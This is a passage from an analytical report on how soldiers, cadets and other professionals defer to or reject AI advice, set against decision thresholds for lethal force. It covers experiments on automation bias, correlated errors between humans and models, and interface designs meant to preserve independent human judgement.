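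Cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These figures understate how often advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, because they include rounds in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. After a rough correction using practice scores, cadets gave up a right answer for a wrong one about 11% of the time and civilians about 35%, compared with 53% for Holbrook's students. Cadets who could still see all or most of the evidence were much harder to mislead.

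Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice and trust one's own judgement, was far more common than automation bias. They count it in about 45% of trials for both groups. This figure is doubtful because the number of trials behind it matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the participant. It therefore seems to include people who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept their answer.

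In one experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. A good officer should consider how well an adviser has been tested, but here the description didn't indicate accuracy, since both kinds of adviser were right equally often. A supplier's assurance can therefore make careful people defer more, whether or not anyone has measured the error rate.

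### When cadets ignored the labels

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian study of 81 officer cadets, found no significant effect of AI advice. The cadets watched video clips of a stranger approaching a comrade and decided whether to shoot, using a mouse to control a remote gun. The stranger produced a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. On-screen labels like those drawn by image-recognition software were correct, incorrect or absent.

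In clear clips, 54 cadets made the right decision 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with an incorrect one. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27. These cadets were right 69.4% of the time with correct labels, 66.7% with none and 72.2% with incorrect ones. The second round had so few people that it could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points.

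The cadets resisted bad labels but were still not good at the task. In the researchers' model, when a stranger in uniform was holding the camera, which had an unusual shape, and the label was wrong, an estimated 68% or so of cadets fired in the clear clips and about 80% in the blurred ones. Correct labels made no significant difference to these rates. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe their cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

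The cadets also remained confident when they were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed, even though later labels were often right. As a result, they got little benefit from labels that could have shown them they were about to shoot a person with a camera. Anyone deciding whether to introduce such a system should find this as worrying as Holbrook's results, in which students followed uninformed advice.

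Several differences could explain the contrast. The Australian cadets felt confident and could see the object during the 20 seconds or so they had to decide, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. A label on a screen is also easier to ignore than a partner who waits for your answer and then disagrees.

The largest military experiments also point towards aversion. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a rebuilt version of a real targeting system's interface. It found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Adding features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion.

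This evidence is important because it comes from military personnel using a realistic tool. It suggests that people become more careful as the number of civilians at risk rises, as a commander would want. But study participants know that someone is watching, and they have no queue of further targets or superior pressing them to work faster. Aversion also doesn't guarantee accuracy, and explanations that make people more willing to accept recommendations help only when the recommendations are right.

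### Following a robot through smoke

None of the volunteers in these studies was in danger, and experiments with evacuation robots suggest that this could matter. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes work by Robinette and colleagues, who showed people a robot that was supposed to lead them to the nearest exit. The robot failed in half of the demonstrations. The researchers then spread smoke and set off a fire alarm. Participants followed the robot even if they had watched it fail, and even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way.

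In earlier versions of the experiment in virtual environments, people did not follow a faulty robot. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger itself may make people more trusting, perhaps because they can share the blame with a robot if things go badly. But real and virtual buildings differ in other ways, and following a guide out of a smoky corridor is a more natural response than firing a missile on a robot's recommendation. The experiments show that seeing a machine fail once does not reliably make people cautious. The Australian cadets reacted in the opposite way, so how people respond to a known error probably depends on what other information they have.

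### What raises deference

**Uncertainty** is the best-supported explanation for why people change their answers after AI advice. In Holbrook's experiments, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at about 66 out of 100, while those who changed it had rated theirs at about 50. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Relying more on advice when unsure is sensible as long as confidence tracks accuracy, but it may not. The Australian cadets, for example, were confident when they shot people holding cameras.

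**People who think highly of the machine** also tend to defer to it more. The more intelligent Holbrook's participants thought the robot was, the more often they reversed their decisions. But they rated it after the task, and some may have called it intelligent to justify having followed it. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports a similar association from another experiment, in which people with a positive view of AI seemed more likely to be misled by it.

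People who know a little about AI may be more likely to change their answers after AI advice than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, experience and familiarity with AI into one score. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, peaked at 25% for people with scores in between, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The differences are modest, and they are between different people, so they don't show how a training course would change any one person. The survey also dates from 2022, and many more people have used AI since then. Still, an agency should test whether a one-day introduction makes its staff more careful with AI advice or only more impressed by it.

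Distrusting AI in principle does little to stop people from being swayed by its advice. In Tossell and colleagues' study, some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but the robot changed as large a share of choices as the human adviser did.

**Professional experience** has mixed effects. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram, and a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Experience may help people recognise a wrong recommendation, but it may also lead them to believe that the machine usually catches every problem.

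**A run of successes** reduces checking. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they could enjoy an excursion or take a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. As the robot kept succeeding, their trust rose quickly and they checked less. In the fourth week the robot failed three days running, and the cat died if the participant hadn't checked. People's own experience with the robot influenced them more than a demonstration of its skills or other users' reviews.

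It is reasonable to trust a machine more as it succeeds, but personal experience is a poor guide to rare failures. By the rule of thumb used for the subway scanners, 21 days without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as one day in seven. According to the review of earlier work in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people learn to rely more on accurate machines than on inaccurate ones in experiments that reveal the right answer after each decision. But a targeting analyst is often not told whether a target was what the software said it was, and can then mistake a lack of complaints for a record of success.

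**Time pressure and workload** are the causes people most often suspect in war, but there is little evidence from decisions about force. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds when the adviser was an AI. Those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and they always came after the easier ones, so the effect of haste can't be separated out. Holbrook and colleagues expect stress and mental load to increase trust in machines, but acknowledge that their own task was not particularly stressful. Several of the Australian cadets complained that their clips were too slow. None of these experiments is evidence that analysts given 20 seconds per target would stay independent of the AI.

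**The organisation** can also require deference. *Summary of "AI Safety and Automation Bias"*, from Georgetown University's CSET, looks for the causes of automation bias in the user, the technical design and the organisation's procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error belongs to the senior officers who wrote the orders, and better training for operators would not fix it. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot missile batteries, in which three people died in total. The automated identification systems failed, but established practice also favoured the automatic settings.

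### When the adviser can argue

Unlike most earlier decision-support systems, language models can generate counterarguments when a person disagrees. If an analyst objects that a vehicle looks like a water tanker, the model may produce three plausible reasons for thinking it is a launcher.

The experiments on killing don't show much about how persuasive an AI would be if it could discuss the evidence. Holbrook's talking robot chose from a stock of phrases, such as telling the participant that it still thought these were allies, and could not discuss the photograph. It could object again just before the participant decided whether to fire a missile. In the first experiment, the reversal rate rose from 58.3% for identifications to 61.9% for decisions about the missile. In the second, it did not rise. Because firing is also a graver choice than identifying a target, the comparison can't isolate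 the effect of repeating an objection.

The adviser in Tossell and colleagues' study argued that its recommendation would mean fewer deaths overall, but it did not respond to the cadets' answers. Nearly half of the cadets still changed their decisions. Few of them wrote that they were simply following the adviser. In the robot group, about half justified their choice by the total number of deaths, the adviser's own argument. People who adopt a machine's reasons as well as its conclusion may be hard to identify afterwards, because their written justifications will look like independent judgement.

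A conversation could also reduce deference. An analyst can ask a language model for the evidence against its recommendation or the date of the image it relied on, which isn't possible with a system that gives only a label. An agency would have to test its own staff to find out whether analysts would ask such questions under pressure, and whether the answers would make them more accurate or only more confident. The test would need to mix wrong recommendations with right ones and record what each analyst thought before the conversation.

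## How much weight the advice deserves

An analyst who disagrees with a decision-support system needs to know how often each of them is right. Someone must also decide how much certainty is required before anyone uses force. Simple arithmetic is enough to answer much of the first question and part of the second, but only under assumptions that often fail in practice.

### When to change one's mind

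Suppose that an analyst classifies 70% of targets correctly and the software 80%. Suppose also that threats and harmless cases are equally common, that each adviser is as accurate on threats as on harmless cases, and that their errors are independent. Only the analyst will be right in 14% of cases (0.7 × 0.2), and only the software in 24% (0.3 × 0.8). They therefore disagree in 38% of cases, and the analyst is right in 37% of those disagreements (14/38).

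If h is the person's accuracy and a is the adviser's, then when they disagree:

chance that the person is right = h(1 − a) ÷ [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

| Adviser's accuracy | Chance that a 70% analyst is right when they disagree | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | The analyst's |
| 70% | 50% | Neither |
| 80% | 37% | The adviser's |
| 95% | 11% | The adviser's |

Under these assumptions, the analyst should switch only if the adviser is more accurate than the analyst. The robot in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues gave random advice, which had a 50% chance of being right, so its disagreement should not have changed anyone's answer.

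The rule changes when threats are rare. Suppose only one case in ten is a real threat. If the software, which is right 80% of the time, reports a threat and the analyst, who is right 70% of the time, sees none, the chance of a threat is 16%. The analyst should keep the original answer of "no threat", even though the software is usually better, because the rarity of threats also counts as evidence.

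Average accuracy can mislead too. An analyst who is right 70% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time about vehicles in full sunlight, and should compare the 95% with the software's accuracy on similar images. Someone who always follows the adviser with the better average can only match that adviser's accuracy. To do better, they need to know which adviser is more accurate on which kinds of cases.

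People can sometimes tell when to trust an AI's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, staff who are worse at a task, and therefore need the advice more, are also worse at telling when it is wrong.

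### From believing to shooting

An analyst who switches to the answer from the software that is 80% accurate should think there is only a 63% chance that the target is a threat. A strike would therefore have a 37% chance of hitting someone harmless.

Whether that is enough depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability of a real threat. Using force has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(wrongful force), and holding back has an expected cost of p × C(missed threat). Force has the lower expected cost only if:

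p > C(wrongful force) ÷ [C(wrongful force) + C(missed threat)]

The same reasoning is standard in other fields. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies it to software that sorts cases into classes. Doctors use a version of it to decide when a disease is likely enough to treat. *The threshold model revisited* credits the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer.

If a wrongful killing counts nine times as heavily as a missed threat, the probability of a real threat must be at least 90% to justify deadly force. If half of all cases are real threats, and an analyst with 70% accuracy and software with 80% accuracy make independent errors, a threat that both report has a 90.3% probability of being real (0.56 ÷ 0.62), just above the threshold. If a wrongful killing counted ten times as heavily, the threshold would be 90.9%, and their agreement would not be enough. It would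 also not be enough if only one case in ten were a real threat, because the probability would then be about 51%.

How much worse it is to use deadly force wrongly than to withhold it wrongly is a moral judgement, so no test can settle it. Yet any cut-off built into software implies an answer. In the Airwars story, the system classed people as fighters from a score of seven out of ten. If that score meant a 70% probability, and the software's label settled whether to attack, the cut-off would imply that killing a civilian is only 2.3 times as bad as sparing a fighter. An agency should choose its own ratio openly and derive the cut-off from it, rather than accept a supplier's default.

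### Should costs alone set the threshold?

Disturbingly, the formula can recommend shooting someone who is very probably innocent. Suppose that a missed attacker would kill ten people, a mistaken shot would kill one innocent person, and all lives count equally. The formula would then recommend shooting anyone whose probability of being an attacker is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

The legal scholar Haque (2012) rejects pure balancing in *Killing in the Fog of War*, arguing that it ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die and would permit soldiers to kill people who are almost certainly civilians. Under Haque's alternative, a soldier may shoot only if they reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, whatever is at stake. Beyond that minimum, the required certainty depends on the costs of error, with extra weight against killing. A soldier who can't reach the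 required certainty must hold fire.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, illustrate Haque's approach with a soldier deciding whether to attack three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier needs the highest level of certainty that they are insurgents. A lower level is enough if they are about to attack a similar number of people, and a reasonable belief is enough if they are about to attack many more.

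Schmitt and Schauss themselves oppose a fixed threshold. They argue that commanders may accept more uncertainty about a more valuable target. Their formula compares the value of a strike's intended effect with the harm from a misidentification, each multiplied by its probability. When the weapon is equally likely to kill whoever is there, the formula reduces to the cost threshold above, but the value of the strike also depends on whether the death would achieve its purpose. If an armed group would replace its commander within a day, killing that commander may achieve little, so the attacker needs to be more certain of the identification. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, since nobody can put exact numbers on these values.

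Philosophers also disagree about whether killing requires a minimum standard of evidence, and how high it should be. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) argues that a standard like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles, and that decision theory can accommodate moral rules against killing better than many people assume. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum standard but sets it at the preponderance of the evidence, or roughly "more likely than not". It rejects adding further weight against killing, which it considers double-counting.

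A floor has a practical advantage even for people who accept the balancing argument. People under pressure easily overestimate the harm a missed threat might do, and a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any shot. A floor limits the damage from a bad estimate, but it will also occasionally lead to deaths when the feared disaster turns out to be real.

### Advice to shoot and advice to hold fire

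If wrongful force is worse than a missed threat, advice to hold fire needs less proof than advice to shoot. Suppose wrongful force is nine times as bad, and a soldier has good reason to be 95% sure that a man is a threat. Independent advice from a system that the man is harmless should stop the soldier from firing if the system is more than 68% accurate. If the soldier is instead 95% sure that the man is harmless and the system reports a threat, the system would have to be more than 99.4% accurate to justify firing. An agency could therefore reasonably use a mediocre system to prompt a second look before a shot, but forbid using it to prompt a shot.

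The asymmetry disappears if wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally harmful. The adviser then needs to be more than 95% accurate to overturn the soldier's view in either direction. The harms may be close to equal when a guard faces someone who appears to be raising a rifle at a crowd. When the target is a man asleep in a house, wrongly holding fire usually does much less harm than wrongly striking, because the attacker can keep watching and strike later but can't undo a strike.

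Enemies can also exploit advice to hold fire. Schmitt and Schauss note that some armed groups deliberately make themselves hard to distinguish from civilians. If fighters learn which clothing or movements the software labels "civilian", they can copy them. Testers should therefore measure how accurate that label is for people trying to deceive the system, as well as for ordinary passers-by.

An agency that demands stronger proof for advice to shoot should check that it did not already account for the same concern when deciding how much worse a wrongful killing is than a missed threat. If it counted a wrongful killing as nine times as bad and then raised the standard of proof again for the same reason, it would leave soldiers and bystanders exposed to more real threats than it intended.

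### When agreement adds little

The 90.3% figure depends heavily on the analyst and the software making errors independently. If they do, both are wrong in 6% of cases. If a shared source of error raises that to 6.3%, the probability that they are right when they agree falls below the 90% threshold. At 10%, the probability is 86%. If the software errs only in cases where the analyst also errs, it is 78%, slightly less than the software's overall accuracy of 80%, because all of the software's mistakes now occur when the two agree.

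An analyst and a program can easily agree because they rely on the same record. If both take a building's use from the same ten-year-old file, they will agree whether or not the file is still right. The second opinion checks that they read the file the same way, but adds no evidence about how the building is used now.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* how much independent evidence can add. In their example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, while independent flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. If the AI mainly summarises the X-ray that the doctor has already read, its flag adds almost nothing to the doctor's.

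People often treat two opinions as independent when they draw on the same evidence, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Their mathematical model measures overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, advice helps even people who make this mistake. When overlap is intermediate, advice from a weak AI makes them less accurate than they would be alone, because they count the same evidence twice. Only a much better AI's advice is worth giving them. When overlap is high, giving them the advice is never the best arrangement.

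The model also predicts that overlap stays about the same when a newer AI extracts more from the same pool of information. An agency that buys a better AI to read the same drone video should therefore not expect a more independent opinion, though a new sensor could provide one.

There is some evidence of correlation neglect among professionals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

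Consulting several AI models can create the same false reassurance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

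Even a unanimous panel of AI advisers can be much less reliable than it looks. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 advisers on a panel would be wrong about once in 20 million cases if they were independent, but about once in 67 if the simulation's underlying scores had a correlation of 0.5.

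Before treating an AI system's agreement as confirmation, an analyst should ask what information the system used that the analyst had not already seen. Agreement based on a new image from another angle deserves real weight, but if nobody can identify any new information, it is safer to give the agreement no weight.

### When nobody knows how good the adviser is

For a single decision, an official should weigh an adviser of unknown accuracy by the average of reasonable estimates of its accuracy. If the official thinks the software is equally likely to be 50% or 90% accurate, the average is 70%, and an analyst who is right 70% of the time has no reason to switch to the software's answer. The estimates must rest on better evidence than the product's appearance.

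Guessing whether the software gives good advice is much more dangerous when an agency is setting a policy for a thousand decisions than when someone is making one. The software will be either good in most of those decisions or useless in all of them, so a wrong guess affects them all. Testing the software before deployment can show which is true.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a system's accuracy. A system that gets eight of ten cases right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 49% to 94%. With 64 right out of 80, the range narrows to about 70% to 87%, which is just enough to conclude that the system is probably better than an analyst who is right 70% of the time.

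Overruling that analyst in order to shoot requires far more. If a threat is as likely as not beforehand, and shooting wrongly is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, software that reports a threat where the analyst sees none must be more than 95.5% accurate to justify shooting. By the rule of thumb used for the subway scanners, demonstrating this would take about 66 test cases without a mistake, so an agency's 20 successful demonstrations are far too few.

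An AI adviser's value depends on how its user responds, so testing the software alone isn't enough. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes testing an adviser with each expert on tasks where mistakes do no harm, and dropping it if the expert does worse with it. In simulations with medical data, the adviser became less useful as the simulated users behaved less like the ones its designers had assumed. Dropping it when it failed the trial prevented those losses. The same safeguard would suit a targeting cell, which could run the trial on archived cases with known outcomes, although results from simulated doctors are only weak evidence about real analysts.

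Until such a test exists, an agency can still use the advice as a reason to look again, but it should not count an untested "threat" label towards the certainty needed for force. It should check an untested warning that the target may be a civilian whenever there is time, because checking does little harm compared with a mistaken strike.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

Doubting AI advice too much also causes errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice. In 21% of all cases, the AI's answer differed from the person's and was right. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of those cases, so they rejected a correct answer in about 14% of all decisions. They tended to keep their first judgement whether the advice was right or wrong.

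This kind of algorithm aversion protected people from some bad advice, but advice that was both wrong and contrary to their own view was uncommon. Combining independent human and AI judgements by a fixed procedure worked better than showing people the advice. When the AI was right, the procedure gave the right answer about 10 percentage points more often.

These people rejected most of the good advice, while Holbrook's volunteers accepted most of the random advice. Telling people to be more sceptical would help the second group and harm the first, so an agency has to measure which mistake its own staff make.

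Larger reviews suggest that advice usually helps people, but that they often don't get its full benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a medium to large gain. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 on average and by 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options.

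When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement that armed forces and police describe. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

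Results vary a lot around the average, which may also have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The newest review, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The researchers used AI agents to find and analyse the experiments, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two, by 0.35, so the review does not support the idea that better AI has solved the problem. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 without the outliers. People gained more when the AI gave explanations or when the two divided the work, but these comparisons were exploratory and don't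 show that either feature caused the larger gain.

The 2024 review is probably the better guide to gun detectors, because most of its studies used older kinds of AI and the 2026 review excluded simple classifiers. Neither can be used to predict how advice affects decisions to kill, since the experiments ranged from medical images to creative writing. For an agency that will keep a person in charge regardless, the relevant figure is how much better people do with AI than alone. The comparison with the person or the AI alone, whichever does better, shows how much accuracy the agency may lose by keeping a person in charge.

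Human judgement can still add something when people and machines make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several people and several AI models did best, because people and machines made systematically different errors. A single tired analyst working from the same information as the software adds much less.

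### Deferring to a better machine

Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have "dirty hands", meaning moral guilt for the harm that follows. The argument is strong if the machine's advantage is real. If unaided reviewers mistook civilians for fighters in 6% of strikes and a tested system did so in 2%, relying on the reviewers would lead to three times as many mistaken strikes on civilians for the same number of strikes overall.

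Others worry about how deferring to AI affects people. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe two of these worries in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Soldiers who can blame a machine may take less care, and soldiers who rarely make moral decisions may lose the ability to make them. The second effect would appear slowly, so a short accuracy trial could not detect it. Dobos and colleagues add that optimists and pessimists both assume soldiers will pay attention to the software, but the Australian cadets described earlier mostly did not.

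The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* questions whether decision-support systems are neutral and objective, and whether better systems reduce the need for human judgement in targeting. Identifying a target does not settle whether to strike it, so a commander can defer to a machine on what the target is and still decide what to do.

This division meets much of the objection, provided that someone has shown the machine to be better in the same conditions. Testers can check this for a school gun detector by using replica guns. It is much harder to check for a list of suspected fighters, because a strike may destroy the evidence of who was there, and an agency may never learn how many of its identifications were wrong. In such cases, it may be impossible to show that the machine is better.

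Even perfect records would not settle the disagreement. In Amin and colleagues' model, if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, decisions by the AI alone eventually become the most accurate. The model counts only errors, so it leaves out any value in having a person decide whether someone should die. Anyone who believes that killing requires a human's own judgement would have to defend that requirement even when it leads to more mistakes.

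## Arranging the decision so that a person can disagree

A unit that adopts a decision-support system has to choose what the reviewer sees and in what order, how much time the reviewer gets, and who helps. None of the experiments on these choices took place in combat or on patrol. The closest ones involved emergency care providers, veterinary radiologists and police investigators. Many of the others gave online volunteers tasks such as planning meals.

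### Whether to show a recommendation

People can't simply disregard a recommendation once they have seen it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same face, as border officers do. Even volunteers who had been told to ignore the AI's answer were more accurate when that answer was right than when it was wrong.

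Withholding recommendations would prevent this, but would also lose the benefit of good ones. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), emergency care providers decided whether patients needed life-saving interventions. They decided better when AI gave them both a summary of the information and a recommendation, but the summary alone made no significant difference.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that software should give evidence for and against several options instead of a verdict. A targeting screen might list the evidence that a vehicle is a launcher and the evidence that it is a water tanker. The order of the list could still sway people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's top two answers to each question. On some hard reasoning and science questions, the second answer was often the correct one,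 and people may have focused on the first.

Advice to hold fire needs less proof than advice to shoot, so a unit could have its software warn when a target may be civilian but, when it detects a threat, show only the evidence, without a recommendation. However, reviewers could soon start to read the absence of a warning as a recommendation to fire.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the advice can compare the two. The record also lets an investigator see later whether the advice changed the decision.

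Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge more accurately if they decide before seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 Spanish volunteers to assess the guilt of defendants in three invented criminal cases. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the volunteers who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards.

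People who judged the case before seeing the AI's wrong assessment lost most of their advantage once they saw it and had to confirm or change their judgement. At that point 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the AI's assessment from the start, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 260 people and clearer cases had the same outcome.

Most of these people did not adopt the AI's answer outright. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did, and another 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. In a decision about force, a middle answer like this is useful if it triggers another look, but dangerous if the procedure treats anything short of a refusal as approval.

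Professionals who judge first may instead give the AI's advice too little weight. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start and eight judged first. Those who saw the results from the start reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

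The radiologists who judged first changed only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. This kept them from following some bad advice, but also some good advice. On the findings that experts dispute least, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the group that did not judge first. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Judging first took no extra time, as both groups spent just over three minutes per image on average.

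Holbrook's volunteers also recorded an answer first, yet they often reversed it when the robot disagreed. They worked from memory, whereas the radiologists could look at the X-ray again and typically had nine years of experience. Recording a judgment first takes little effort and is worth requiring, but it probably protects decision-makers only if they can look at the evidence again.

### Scores, sources and dates

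Designers display uncertainty so that people will doubt the weakest outputs most. An overall accuracy figure can't do this, because it doesn't show which outputs are wrong. In one experiment, Kokje and colleagues told 94 students that a face-matching program was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The program was the same each time and about 93% accurate, and the stated figure made no significant difference to the students' performance.

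Scores for individual cases did little better. Seeing a similarity score beside each verdict helped 75 online volunteers slightly when the verdict was right, but not when it was wrong.

A warning symbol can also influence people more than the score beside it. The veterinary radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding, and a red triangle if the confidence was 60% or more. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off (55% to 59%) and 48% of those just above it (60% to 65%). Those who made their own judgement first reported 25% and 40%. Findings above the cut-off may have been somewhat easier to see, but the larger jump among radiologists who saw the triangles from the start suggests that the symbol itself had an effect. A unit should test its display without coloured symbols before assuming that people read the numbers.

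The most useful number is usually the share of similar alerts in the same place that turned out to be correct. Agudo and colleagues note that officials who use RisCanvi, a program that assesses whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, don't see this figure. Only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend.

The case for showing sources and dates rests more on reasoning than on experiments. For a building like the school in Minab, the date shown must be when someone last observed the building, since a clerk may have edited the file more recently without checking it. A small date in a corner is also easy to miss, so the software could block approval of any target with an old record until someone confirms the target's current use.

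### Explanations

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online volunteers pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. Some got advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Advice with explanations raised the share of correctly identified ingredients from 42% to 56% overall. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice with explanations were right only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI.

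Explanations seem to help more when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A reviewer can check an outline around a supposed rifle in seconds, but might need hours to verify a paragraph explaining why a man's movements suggest he is a courier. A hurried reviewer will probably just judge whether the paragraph sounds plausible.

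The main military evidence on explanations is the Israeli experiment described earlier, in which they reduced aversion to the advice.

### Forced pauses and questions

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this by making people wait for the advice, ask for it or decide first. With these interruptions, people followed wrong advice about which ingredient was high in carbohydrates 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they simply saw the advice with explanations. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 27% of the time, which is better than the 8% with advice and explanations alone but still far below the 49% without AI.

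Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57% compared with 56%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing people to think also made them less likely to follow correct advice.

Results were worse in a task much closer to decisions about force, assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *AI Watchdog*, three such measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in a study of 373 people. They worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy demanding thought. People often find the most effective measures frustrating, and too much interruption can reduce performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A reviewer who has to justify every approval in a text box may soon start pasting in the same sentence each time.

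"What would you see if this were a water tanker, and have you looked for it?" is a better question than "Are you sure?" because it sends the reviewer back to the evidence. *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of police investigators, recommends building a similar method into training and case reviews. Its exploratory results suggest that experienced staff need such questions too, because officers from the criminal investigation office rated an innocent suspect as more likely to be guilty than less specialised officers did.

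### A second reviewer with separate information

A second reviewer helps most when they don't know what the first reviewer or the software concluded. Suppose each reviewer misses one in five wrong labels. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one wrong label in 25, but if the second reviewer endorses whatever the first one approved, one in five will still get through. The second reviewer should start from the unlabelled images, preferably with evidence from another sensor or a human source as well.

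Using more AI advisers may make it harder for a person to disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats the pressure to conform as a drawback to weigh against any gain in accuracy from using several AIs.

Reviewers shouldn't have to request a second opinion themselves. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who made a judgment before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as an outside auditor or a committee, should settle disagreements between the person and the AI.

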